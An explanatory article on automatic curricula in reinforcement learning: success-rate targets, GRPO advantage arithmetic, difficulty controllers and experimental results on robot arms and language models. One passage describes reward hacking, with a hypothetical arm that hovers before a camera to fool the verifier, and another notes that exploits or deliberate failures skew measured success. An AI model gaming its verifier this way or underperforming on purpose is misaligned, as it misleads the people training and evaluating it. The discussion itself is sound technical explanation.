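# Automatic curricula that adjust task difficulty or success thresholds in reinforcement learning

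## Reinforcement learning and what an automatic curriculum changes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something and receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that it does more of what scored well. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and, in recent years, language models that solve mathematical and programming problems. A curriculum is a plan for what the program practises, usually with easy problems before hard ones. An automatic curriculum revises that plan during training, based on the program's results. It typically makes the practice easier when the program fails at almost everything and harder when it succeeds at almost everything.

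### The training loop

The learner is the program being trained, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For a robot arm, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the joint angles and the target position and outputs a movement. A task is one problem on which the learner can score well or badly. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng et al., 2020) formally defines a task as a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward for each change, and a set of starting and ending states. An attempt is one run from start to end. Its rewards add up to the return, which the learner should make as large as possible.

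*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced FetchReach as a test for new methods, and it is a standard beginner's exercise. A simulated arm with seven joints has to move its gripper to a point in space picked by the simulator. The policy moves the gripper 25 times a second, and each step earns a reward of 0 if the gripper is within 5 cm of the point and −1 if it is not. After a batch of attempts, the training algorithm updates the network's weights so that the policy favours movements that led to higher returns. Then the simulator picks new points and the loop repeats.

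The update works only if some attempts score better than others. An untrained arm moves more or less at random. If it never comes within 5 cm of the point, every attempt has the same return, however close it came, and the returns give no basis for favoring one movement over another. FetchReach is easy enough that this hardly matters, and all four methods that Plappert and colleagues tried on it succeeded.

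Luo, Kasaei and Schomaker (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching using Continuous Curriculum Learning*, trained an industrial robot arm to match both a position and an orientation, with a reward of 1 for a match and −0.02 for anything else. When they required the final precision from the start, the arm's success rate was 0% after more than 52 hours of training. When they instead started with a loose tolerance (0.25, on a scale that averages the error in metres with the error in radians) and gradually tightened it, the arm succeeded in 71.5% of simulated tests and 70.5% of tests on the physical robot after less than 20 hours of training.

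Training for longer would not always have helped. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a learner that must turn a string of bits into a target string by flipping one bit at a time. The reward is −1 at every step until the strings match. A standard algorithm solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits. At 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so in practice the learner will never see a reward other than −1, however cleverly it explores.

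An arm that always succeeds has the opposite trouble. Suppose the only score is pass or fail at the end of an attempt, and the hand always finishes within 5 cm. A finish 4.9 cm away earns exactly what a finish 1 mm away earns, so nothing pushes the arm towards greater precision. (In FetchReach the −1 per step still favours arriving sooner, but that pressure also runs out once the arm is as quick as it can be.)

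Another option is to give partial credit for getting closer to the goal, which often works. When Luo and colleagues used a reward based on distance, their simulated arm reached 95% success without a curriculum, and starting with a looser success threshold added only about three percentage points. But someone has to design the partial credit, and it can encourage the wrong behavior. Plappert and colleagues note that a robot hand may do better to grasp an object firmly before turning it, whereas a distance-based reward encourages turning it immediately. For many tasks, such as a mathematical problem with a single right answer, it is unclear what "closer" would mean.

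### What the curriculum adjusts

A curriculum can change the problems a learner trains on without changing the learning algorithm. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this as an indirect form of exploration, because the learner searches the same way as before but now has some chance of finding a reward. An automatic curriculum runs as a feedback loop that measures the learner's performance, adjusts the practice accordingly, and lets the learner train before measuring again.

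An automatic curriculum can change which task the learner practises. For example, if an arm learning to reach for points already reaches those on its left reliably and is still improving on the right, the curriculum can pick more points on the right.

An automatic curriculum can also change how hard the task is. The hand might start each attempt 10 cm from the point, then 20 cm and then 50 cm away as its success rate rises. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) reports that moving the starting position back in this way is especially effective where rewards are rare.

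Or it can change what counts as success. The point and the starting position stay put, and the hand must come within 5 cm, later within 2. This differs from the other two changes in that nothing in the physical task is any different, only the scoring. (Which task and how hard are less cleanly separable, since a new point is usually also an easier or a harder one.)

If the tolerance changes during training, the learner would receive contradictory feedback about the same position, because a hand 3 cm from the target point succeeds under one tolerance and fails under another. Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave the current tolerance to the policy as an extra input, and Luo and colleagues did the same. Fournier and colleagues tested a simple two-joint arm with four tolerances. Training on a random mixture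 of the four gave better results at the strictest tolerance than training only on that one, and choosing among them by the arm's measured progress did better still. They suspect that this is partly because a movement accurate enough for a strict tolerance is also accurate enough for every looser one, whereas reaching one point does not count as reaching another.

The word "automatic" matters here, because a curriculum can also follow a timetable. The tolerance that Luo and colleagues used was

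ε = e_m + ((s − k)/s)^α × (e_0 − e_m),

where e_0 is the starting tolerance, e_m the final one, s the number of training rounds over which the tightening takes place, k the current round and α a constant that shapes the curve. Only k changes during training. The bar tightens at the same pace whether the arm is improving or stuck, so there is no feedback and this is not an automatic curriculum. They preferred it that way, on the grounds that repeated testing of the learner costs computation and yields information that is already out of date. Fournier and colleagues paid that cost, stopping every 1,000 steps to test the arm on ten points at each tolerance.

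### Where the idea came from

Animal trainers had the idea of adjusting success thresholds before reinforcement learning researchers did. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* defines shaping as the reinforcement of successive approximations to a target behaviour. The term comes from "How to Teach Animals", an article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Luo and colleagues describe his best-known case, in which he taught a pigeon to bowl. Waiting for the complete behaviour was hopeless, so Skinner rewarded anything roughly in the right direction, and within minutes the pigeon was bowling competently. Later researchers expressed the rising threshold as a formula called the percentile schedule.

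The idea reached machine learning by 1985, when Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, trained a program to balance a pole on a moving cart by giving it easier versions of the problem first. They chose the sequence by hand, and they explained why it helped. When the only feedback is failure or no failure, the learner faces what Selfridge and Marvin Minsky had earlier named the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hill, because the ground is level at both the bottom and the top and there is no slope to follow. Easier tasks bring the learner to a better part of the landscape, and the designer doesn't need to know its shape in detail.

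Yoshua Bengio and others popularised the term "curriculum learning" in a 2009 paper on the order in which to show training examples to neural networks. Two surveys from 2020 established much of the vocabulary for reinforcement learning. Narvekar and colleagues treated a curriculum as an ordering of tasks or of individual experiences, and distinguished the tasks a learner trains on from the final task. Portelas and colleagues defined automatic curriculum learning and classified its methods by why people use them, what they control and what they optimise. Narvekar and colleagues date the first applications to the early 1990s, but Portelas and colleagues start with the pole-balancing work, which is earlier.

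### Practice tasks and target tasks

Target tasks are the ones the designer wants the learner to do well, and practice tasks are the ones it trains on. Portelas and colleagues define the objective of an automatic curriculum as finding the rule for selecting practice tasks that maximises performance on the target tasks alone after a given number of training steps. Designers can rarely optimise this directly, because the effect of current practice on the final result shows up only much later. Curricula therefore select tasks using substitutes that can be measured during training, such as the learner's recent improvement on the practice tasks.

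Good results on the practice tasks may not carry over to the final task. With a tolerance of 25 cm, an arm could count as reaching many target points by keeping its hand in the middle of the workspace, but this would be useless with a tolerance of 2 cm. Selfridge and colleagues saw a similar problem when they made the push on the cart stronger in one direction, which is roughly like tilting the track. A program trained on one tilt did not work well on the other. They had to switch between the tilts several times, training the program until it succeeded each time, before a single policy could handle both.

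Whether a curriculum has saved anything also depends on whether the practice counts as a cost. Narvekar and colleagues call it weak transfer when the comparison ignores practice time and strong transfer when it includes it. The pole-balancing results allow the stricter comparison. Selfridge and colleagues counted how many times the program failed before it kept the pole up for 10,000 time steps, a little over three minutes:

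| Target task | Failures, training on the target only | Failures, practice first | Total with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole ten times heavier | 86 | 68 on the standard pole, then 20 | 88 |
| Pole two-thirds as long and heavy | 119 | 67 on the full-size pole, then 6 | 73 |
| Track of 2 m instead of 4.8 m | more than 250 | 64, 4, 9 and 5 on ever shorter tracks | 82 |

The gain for the short track is large whether or not the earlier training is counted. For the heavy pole, training on the standard pole first saved nothing once that training was counted, so there is a gain only if the designer needed the standard pole balanced anyway.

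In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) argue that curricula commonly rely on local signals, which can miss how much learning one task now will help with other tasks later. They had a language model estimate this later benefit and tested the method on 256 goals in the computer game Craftax. When the aim was to do well across all the goals, the method's benefit depended on how the learner transferred skills between tasks. It ranged from a modest gain in learning speed to a larger gain that lasted to the end of training.

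### Verifiers, exploits and GRPO

The verifier is the program or model that determines whether an attempt succeeded. In FetchReach, it is a distance check inside the simulator, which records the gripper's exact position. For a language model doing mathematics, it is often a short program that compares the final answer with a known one.

An exploit is behaviour that the verifier rewards even though it does not do the intended task, and learning an exploit is called reward hacking. If the verifier judged the arm from a single camera image, a hand hovering between the camera and the point would appear to touch the point and would earn the full reward. A curriculum makes this worse in one respect, because it usually takes its measurements from the same verifier. When the arm learns to hover, the curriculum moves it on to harder points as if it had mastered reaching.

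The pole-balancing experiments contain a milder example of this. Selfridge and colleagues added a small penalty, a tenth of the penalty for failing, whenever the pole was within one degree of vertical, to see whether the program could learn to avoid that region. The program cut its time there from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty cut the time further, but it also made crashing the cart into the end of the track relatively more attractive, and the program failed more often. The combined penalties favored behavior the designers did not want, although nothing fooled the verifier.

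Much of the recent work on curricula concerns language models, and much of that uses an update rule called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Here the policy is the language model and an attempt is one written answer. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the verifier scores each one. The training algorithm then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict the score. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of computation.

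In the form that *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) sets out, an answer with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and A determines how strongly, and in which direction, the update pushes. Say the model writes eight answers and two are right, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The same figure applies to every word of an answer, sound steps and unsound ones alike. Nothing but the verifier's score enters the calculation, which means that an exploit counts for as much as an honest solution.

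If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so r − mean is zero for each answer and the model learns nothing from the question in that round. (Many versions of GRPO also include a term that holds the model near its starting point, but that term doesn't reflect which answers were good.) The arm had the same problem, which here arises both when a question is too easy and when it is too hard. The questions worth practising therefore tend to be those the model gets right some of the time.

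## How success rate affects what a learner gains from a task

Many curricula for language models aim for questions that the model answers correctly about half the time. A short calculation supports this choice by showing that, with pass-or-fail rewards, the training update tends to be largest when the success rate p (the probability that the current policy succeeds on a task) is 0.5. But a large update isn't necessarily useful, and some learners do best at other success rates. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found mixed evidence on whether practice near p = 0.5 produces the best learner in the end.

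### The argument for one half

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The average reward is then p. A success lies 1 − p above that average and a failure lies p below it, so the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

If a learner receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of the reward is zero when the success rate p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Training works by comparing attempts, and attempts differ most when p = 0.5.

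In a very large group, the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage formula is √(p(1 − p)), so a success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.5 these are +1 and −1. At p = 0.05 they are about +4.4 and −0.23, so each rare success pushes the policy hard and each of the many failures pushes it only slightly. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Job*, averaged the size of these pushes, ignoring their sign:

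p × √((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p) × √(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p)).

This also peaks at p = 0.5, and they suggest on this basis that training should favour questions with a 50% success rate.

The effect of a task's success rate p on the size of GRPO's advantages depends on whether they are normalized and how their size is averaged. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the average absolute advantage at p = 0.05 44% of its value at p = 0.5. Without this division, the average would be 2p(1 − p), and the figure would be 19%. If one instead averages the squares of the normalized advantages, the result is exactly 1 for every p between 0 and 1, so by this measure no success rate is better than any other.

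Small groups give a stronger reason to avoid tasks with very high or very low success rates. If each answer is independently right with probability p, the chance that a group of eight has both right and wrong answers to compare is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

| Success rate p | Variance | Average size of advantage (large group) | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed |
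|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 34% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 8% | 15% |

The figures are symmetric around 0.5, so those for 0.95 are the same as those for 0.05. At p = 0.01, the model has to generate about 100 answers, in groups of eight, for every mixed group. At p = 0.25, it wastes only one group in ten. The calculation is therefore a good reason to skip tasks that are nearly impossible or nearly certain, but a weak reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.25.

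Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, went from the advantages to the update itself. They showed that the size of the expected GRPO update on a question is

√(p(1 − p)) × D.

Here D measures the difference between the weight change that would make right answers more likely and the one that would make wrong answers more likely. If B limits how strongly any one word or word-piece can pull on the network's weights, and answers have at most T of them, then the update can be no larger than 2BT√(p(1 − p)). The success rate therefore limits the size of the update, but the actual size also depends on D, which varies from question to question and can be zero even at p = 0.5, as when the task is to guess a coin toss. Mahrooghi and colleagues offer the analysis as a simplified intuition, not a full account of training.

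### The 85% rule

In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson and colleagues (2019) studied a different kind of learner, which sorts examples into two classes and improves by gradient descent, adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce its errors. They found that it learns fastest when it gets about 85% of its training examples right.

To see why, suppose the learner has to judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Call the strength of the drift Δ. Noise blurs the learner's reading of the drift, and training makes the reading more precise. Call the precision β. The learner is right unless the noise is large enough to push the reading over to the wrong side, so its accuracy is F(βΔ), where F(x) is the probability that the noise stays below x. A small increase in precision then raises accuracy in proportion to

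Δ × f(βΔ),

where f is the probability density of the noise, a bell curve in the standard case. When the drift is very weak, Δ is close to zero and extra precision hardly helps. When the drift is very strong, f is close to zero, because the learner is almost always right already. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise the product is largest where βΔ = 1, and the accuracy there is about 84%, or roughly the 85% of the title.

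The optimal success rate depends on the noise distribution. It falls to 82% for Laplacian noise and 75% for Cauchy noise, both of which produce extreme values more often than Gaussian noise does.

The 85% rule also assumes that each question has two possible answers. Blind guessing then succeeds 50% of the time, so a learner gains nothing from examples at that success rate. A language model that has to write out a number will almost never guess it correctly, so a 50% success rate on such a question reflects real but unreliable ability. The 85% rule therefore does not carry over directly to GRPO on mathematics, and the GRPO calculation does not refute it.

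Wilson and colleagues also showed that training at the best accuracy, 85%, is exponentially faster than training at a fixed difficulty. This comparison favors 85% because examples of fixed difficulty become too easy as the learner improves, while staying at 85% requires making them harder. The result is much weaker evidence of how 85% compares with, say, 75% maintained in the same way.

### What the autocurriculum theorems prove

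A curriculum can also adapt to the learner's results without aiming for a particular success rate. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* that this can make training much more efficient. They compared it with training that treats every question alike, so their theorems do not show that questions of medium difficulty are best.

In this setting, the learner receives questions drawn at random from the target tasks and must learn to answer all but a small fraction ε of them correctly. It has a verifier that checks final answers without error and a set of candidate models, at least one of which is always right. A number d measures how varied that set is.

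Suppose a teacher can write a full worked solution to any question, but doing so takes effort. Fitting a model to solutions for every question requires roughly d/ε solutions, while the curriculum algorithm, AutoTune, requires roughly d. AutoTune still needs about d/ε questions, but most of them only require the verifier to check whether the current answer is right, which takes little effort.

AutoTune achieves this by training a series of models and taking their majority vote, a technique known as boosting. Before each round, the verifier checks how many of the existing models answer each question correctly. The algorithm then gives the most weight to questions where one more correct vote would most help secure a correct majority. Late in the process, it gives little weight to questions that nearly every model has failed, because too few rounds remain to secure a correct majority on them.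 Each new model has to answer only three quarters of its own questions correctly. The vote's errors shrink by a constant factor each round, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

In reinforcement learning there is no teacher, and the learner has to find correct solutions by sampling from a starting model. The theorem for this case assumes that the starting model produces the right reasoning with probability at least 1/C on every question. Without a curriculum, finding a correct solution to each question takes roughly dC/ε generated answers in total. With one, it takes roughly dC + d/ε, because only about d questions need the long search. If d is 100, C is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, that is 10 million answers against 110,000. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which could be large.)

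The reinforcement learning theorem makes the strong assumptions that each candidate model always gives the same answer to the same question and that each question has exactly one right answer. Rajaraman and colleagues extend the teacher result to models that answer with some randomness, but guarantee only that the resulting model answers correctly at least 60% of the time on all but a fraction ε of questions. The saving in worked solutions disappears if the learner must reproduce the teacher's reasoning as well as the final answer, since the verifier cannot detect a mistake in the reasoning. When the starting model has no realistic chance of solving a question, the method drops it.

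The theorems also don't cover GRPO, because it keeps updating a single model, whereas AutoTune trains several in separate rounds. Rajaraman and colleagues describe existing methods that filter for questions of middling difficulty as heuristic versions of their principle, but prove nothing about those methods.

### Whether practice at one half gives the best final result

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested whether always practising on problems of middling difficulty produces the best model. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on GSM8K, which has 7,473 school-level word problems for training and a separate test set. The model answered each problem eight times, and the problem counted towards the update only if the share of correct answers fell within the curriculum's current range of success rates, called the difficulty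 band.

One version kept the band at 0.375 to 0.625, or three to five right answers out of eight, for the whole run. Another started with an easy band (0.625 to 0.875) and moved through five overlapping bands towards harder problems, changing bands when the model stopped improving on 128 problems set aside for the current band. Li and colleagues also ran standard GRPO on all the problems, and a curriculum that ordered them from easy to hard before training and never revised the order. They ran each version with the same three random seeds.

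| Training | Test accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6141 |
| Standard GRPO | 0.6444 ± 0.0026 |
| Medium band throughout | 0.6449 ± 0.0024 |
| Easy to hard, order fixed in advance | 0.6522 ± 0.0022 |
| Moving band, after the 0.25–0.5 stage | 0.6591 ± 0.0077 |
| Moving band, after 100 more updates at 0.125–0.375 | 0.6405 ± 0.0053 |

Staying in the medium band gave almost exactly the same result as not selecting problems. Moving on to the somewhat harder band added 1.4 percentage points, and moving on again lost more than that gain. All three seeds showed the same pattern.

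The formula for the average advantage ranks the bands differently from the results. It gives between 0.97 and 1 for groups in the medium band, which had three to five right answers out of eight, and between 0.87 and 1 for groups with two to four. The medium band therefore had a slightly stronger signal but a worse result. Groups without any signal also can't explain the drop in the hardest band, because every group counted there had one to three right answers. Perhaps more of the rare successes on hard problems came from faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right number, but the experiment did not examine this.

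The differences are small, since 1.4 points is about 19 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. In one respect the comparison favours the other methods, because Li and colleagues reported the best test score that standard GRPO, the fixed order and the medium band reached at any point in the run, but chose the moving-band model without looking at the test set. No run practised on the 0.25–0.5 band from the start, so the gain could come from the harder band or from the sequence of bands that led to it. More training alone is an unlikely explanation, because with the first seed, the run that stayed in the medium band peaked at 450 updates and had lost two points by 650.

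Fixing the order of problems in advance, which required no measurement during training, produced about half of the moving band's advantage over standard GRPO. This is surprising given how much the difficulty of individual problems changed. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 of the training problems through a run of standard GRPO, sampling 32 answers per problem at each test. The average success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80. Only 56 of the 270 problems in the medium band at the start were in it at the end, and 104 of the 160 problems in it at the end had started outside it.

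Some of this movement is measurement noise. An estimate near 0.5 from 32 answers has a standard error of about 0.09, and only 59% of the medium problems were still in the band after 100 steps. Just over half of all the problems changed direction at least once if the cutoff for a shift is 0.125, but only 5% did if it is 0.25. Noise doesn't explain the later losses well, though, because the share of the original medium problems still in the band kept falling, to 27% at step 1,000 and 21% at the end. The ranking of problems from easy to hard was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between start and finish, which may be why the fixed order still worked.

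Mahrooghi and colleagues got a better result for questions of middling difficulty. Their method, Goldilocks, uses a second, smaller language model, the Selector, to predict the standard deviation of the rewards that the learner's answers to a question would earn. Each time the learner needs a question, the Selector scores eight random candidates, and the learner usually gets the one with the highest score. One time in five, the learner gets a random candidate, so that the Selector also receives results for questions that would not have been chosen by score.

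They trained five models on OpenMathReasoning, a set of more than three million math problems, and tested them on 5,000 others from the same set. They compared Goldilocks with standard GRPO and with Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL), an earlier method that predicts the success rate on each question and picks the questions with predicted rates closest to 0.5. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved after the same number of training steps.

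| Model | Standard GRPO | PCL | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0 | 14.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 37.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.0 | 53.9 | 56.7 |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 50.6 | 52.6 |

Goldilocks matched the final accuracy of standard GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer steps. Both used the same eight processors, but Goldilocks used one of them to run its Selector. PCL also targets tasks with intermediate success rates, but it did worse than standard GRPO on four of the five models.

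Mahrooghi and colleagues explain the difference by what each method predicts. Suppose the predictor cannot tell two kinds of question apart, one with a success rate of 0.05 and the other with 0.95, and they are equally common. Its best estimate of the success rate is 0.5 for all of them, which looks ideal. But the variance of the rewards on each question is 0.0475, not 0.25. In general, if the success rates of questions that look alike to the predictor have mean μ and variance τ², the average variance of the rewards is

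μ(1 − μ) − τ².

A network trained to directly predict the spread of the rewards gives such questions a low score. This account fits the training records of Qwen2.5-7B, in which PCL kept the average reward closer to 0.5 than Goldilocks did but produced more groups where every answer got the same reward. An average success rate of one half across a batch is therefore no evidence that the individual questions are moderately difficult.

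Mahrooghi and colleagues ran PCL themselves. They repeated the comparison between Goldilocks and standard GRPO over several seeds for only one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Goldilocks still did better, averaging 44.5% over four seeds against 40.3% for GRPO.

The size of the problem set may partly explain why Goldilocks beat standard GRPO while the medium band on GSM8K did not. A run on three million problems covers only some of them, so it matters a good deal which ones. Standard GRPO can work through all 7,473 problems in GSM8K. When Mahrooghi and colleagues trained on Polaris, a set of about 50,000 questions, Goldilocks still beat standard GRPO on all five models, but by as little as 0.3 points. On the largest model it lost to MoPPS, a method that keeps a record of past results on each question. The researchers did not try a target harder than the middle, so their experiments don't show whether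 a harder band would have done better.

In both sets of experiments, the test problems came from the same source as the practice problems. When the target tasks are more specific, a question can have an ideal success rate and still teach the learner little that it needs. Hübotter and colleagues started with a pool of about 265,000 questions in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. For each benchmark, they used the model's internal representations to pick the 1,000 questions that seemed most informative about it, ignoring difficulty. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 20.9% on programming contest problems from Codeforces. Training on 1,000 random questions from the pool raised this to 27.8%, and training on the selected questions raised it to 33.4%. Drawing the random questions only from programming closed only part of the gap between random and selected questions.

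Hübotter and colleagues then also filtered questions by difficulty for a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, admitting only those with an estimated success rate between 0.2 and 0.6. This improved the model's average score on three mathematics benchmarks. They think such a filter helps mainly when the questions in the pool are badly matched to the model's ability.

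## Rules that raise or lower difficulty to hold a success rate

An automatic curriculum needs a rule for when to change the difficulty and by how much. This rule, called a controller, works much like a thermostat, with a target success rate instead of a target temperature. The controllers now used for language models look quite different from one another, but simple arithmetic explains much of what they do and how they fail.

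### Where a controller settles

Suppose a robot arm has to reach a target point. The controller starts it 10 cm away for 20 attempts and counts the successes. If there are 16 or more (80%), the next 20 attempts start from 12 cm. If there are 8 or fewer (40%), they start from 8 cm. Otherwise the distance stays the same. The count then resets and the cycle repeats. This rule does not settle at one particular success rate, because any rate between 40% and 80% usually leaves the distance unchanged.

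A staircase rule changes the difficulty after every attempt, and it does have a resting point. Let the difficulty rise by u after a success and fall by d after a failure. If the success rate is p, the average change per attempt is

p × u − (1 − p) × d,

which is zero when

p = d/(u + d).

When the success rate is above the resting rate, the difficulty tends to rise, which brings the success rate back down. When it is below, the difficulty tends to fall. Equal steps give a resting rate of 50%. For a target of 80%, the step down after a failure (d) must be four times the step up after a success (u), so the arm might start 1 mm farther away after each success and 4 mm closer after each failure. The arm's skill determines the distance at which it settles, but not its success rate there, which depends only on the ratio of the two steps.

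A learner that is still improving will succeed slightly more often than this. If the difficulty has to rise by v per attempt to keep up, the success rate settles at p = (d + v)/(u + d). With u = 1 mm, d = 4 mm and an improvement of 0.1 mm per attempt, the arm would succeed 82% of the time.

Another version raises the difficulty only after two successes in a row and lowers it by the same amount after any failure. From a fresh start, the next change is upward with probability p² and downward with probability 1 − p². These are equal when p² = 0.5, so the success rate rests near 71%. Requiring three successes in a row moves it to about 79%. (All of this assumes small steps, and a success rate that falls steadily as difficulty rises.)

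### Noise, delay and forgetting

The fraction of attempts that succeed is only an estimate of the true success rate p. With n independent attempts, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, that is about 11 percentage points for 20 attempts and 3.5 points for 200. The estimate also depends on which attempts the verifier marks as successful, so exploits would inflate it and deliberate failures would lower it.

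Noise can cause a controller to promote a learner too early. An arm with a true success rate of 65% has a 12% chance of succeeding in at least 16 of 20 attempts. If the controller checks ten times and the arm does not improve, there is about a 72% chance that at least one check promotes it. A single check on 200 attempts, with the same 80% threshold, would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of promoting it. However, the larger sample delays promotion, so a learner that improves during those 200 attempts spends some of them on tasks that have become too easy.

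Delay can also make the difficulty oscillate. Suppose the controller averages the last 200 attempts and keeps them after a promotion. The old successes still dominate the average, so the controller promotes the learner again, perhaps several times, before new failures bring the average down. Once the failures dominate, it lowers the difficulty too far. Emptying the record after each change prevents this, but doesn't help if the levels are too far apart. An arm that succeeds 95% of the time at one level and 30% at the next will bounce between them without ever practising at a moderate success rate.

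A controller that draws tasks only from the current level can also cause forgetting, since training on hard tasks may damage skills the learner needs for easy ones. The measured success rate won't show this, because the learner no longer attempts easy tasks.

### The robot hand of 2019

OpenAI used a two-threshold controller to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) calls the method automatic domain randomization. The policy learned entirely in simulation. Because no simulator reproduces a real hand exactly, the researchers varied the simulated physics, hoping that a policy that could handle many versions would also work on the real hand.

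Each randomized quantity, such as friction or gravity, had a range that began as a single value. To test whether a range could grow, the algorithm set one quantity to one end of its range, drew the others at random from theirs, and recorded how many goals the simulated hand achieved. It kept a separate record for each end of each range. When a record held enough results, the algorithm averaged them and cleared the record. It moved that end of the range outward if the average was above the upper threshold, and back in if the average was below the lower threshold.

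Testing at the ends of each range matters because an average over the whole range would mostly reflect conditions the policy could already handle. The ranges grew outward from their starting values, so training still included the early conditions, which should limit forgetting.

On the simpler task of turning a block, policies trained with growing ranges did well in simulation much sooner than policies trained with any of four fixed settings. Among the fixed settings, learning was slower when the ranges were wider. On the physical hand, a policy trained with growing ranges for about two weeks averaged 13.3 successful turns in a row over ten trials. A policy trained for the same time with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7, but the researchers had not retuned those ranges after changing the hardware. Their best cube policy, trained for months, completed at least half of a scramble in six of ten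 trials and a full scramble in two of those six. It relied on sensors inside the cube to report the angles of the faces.

### Discarding questions that teach nothing

With language models, the crudest way to control difficulty is to discard questions after the model has answered them. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO that several later methods build on, drops every question whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new questions until the batch is full. This filter needs no difficulty levels or target success rate. *DAPO* added it because the model answered more and more questions perfectly as training went on, which left fewer questions in each batch that contributed to the update.

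Generating the discarded answers takes computation. *DAPO* reports that this need not slow training much, because a few very long answers often determine how long a batch takes. The run with the filter reached the same performance sooner than the run without it.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter pushes training towards a narrow band of medium questions, since the answers in a hard question's group are usually all wrong. "Narrow" seems too strong for groups of 16. At that size, questions with a 5% success rate pass the filter more than half the time, though questions at 1% rarely do. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes generating more answers to hard questions, while *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter and gives extra weight to correct answers on the hard questions that pass it.

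### Generating problems at the right level

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) adjusted the difficulty of problems before the model answered them. They built 400 environments, each a program that generates one kind of problem at any level of difficulty and checks the answers. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher level means a longer list of numbers.

Every environment starts at level 0 and has its own controller, which tracks accuracy only on problems from the highest level currently in use. Once the number of attempts at that level exceeds a minimum, the controller adds the next level if at least 90% were right, and restarts the count either way. Each new problem is equally likely to come from any level in a window. Once the window reaches its maximum width, adding a level at the top removes the lowest one.

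The top level never goes down, so the model can't be moved back if a lucky streak promotes it too early. The damage is limited because the window still includes easier levels and the next promotion requires 90% at the new level. Zeng and colleagues also designed the levels so that harder problems contain the easier ones. For example, a model that can sort eleven numbers can also sort ten. This design reduces the risk of forgetting when a level leaves the window.

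A 90% threshold determines when the model is promoted and is not a target success rate. At the top level, the model succeeds less than 90% of the time until just before a promotion. The mix also includes levels it has already passed, so it is easier overall than the top level alone. Zeng and colleagues also used DAPO's filter, which removes many of the problems that have become too easy.

The first experiments compared the adaptive rule with fixed difficulty ranges in two environments, sorting and multiplication, each used separately. With only levels 0 and 1, the model eventually mastered everything and the share of useful problems fell to zero. With levels 0–20 or 0–100, useful problems remained but were much scarcer than under the adaptive rule. The adaptive rule did about as well as the 0–20 range or better, even on test problems drawn from almost exactly that range.

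They then trained four models on 256 environments together. After 400 steps, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12 depending on the environment. Training with a fixed range of 0–20 in every environment gave consistently worse results on 50 environments not used in training. This is good evidence against using one wide range for every environment, but a weaker test of adaptation itself, because much of the 0–20 range was above the levels the models reached. Fixed ranges chosen separately for each environment might have done better, although choosing 256 by hand would be impractical.

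The main result came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original training data. Training it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 processor-hours raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing the original training for 3,600 hours raised it by 0.49. The two runs used different problems as well as different ways of choosing them, so the controllers account for only part of the difference. In separate tests, training on more environments also improved results on unfamiliar ones.

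### Moving through a fixed set of problems

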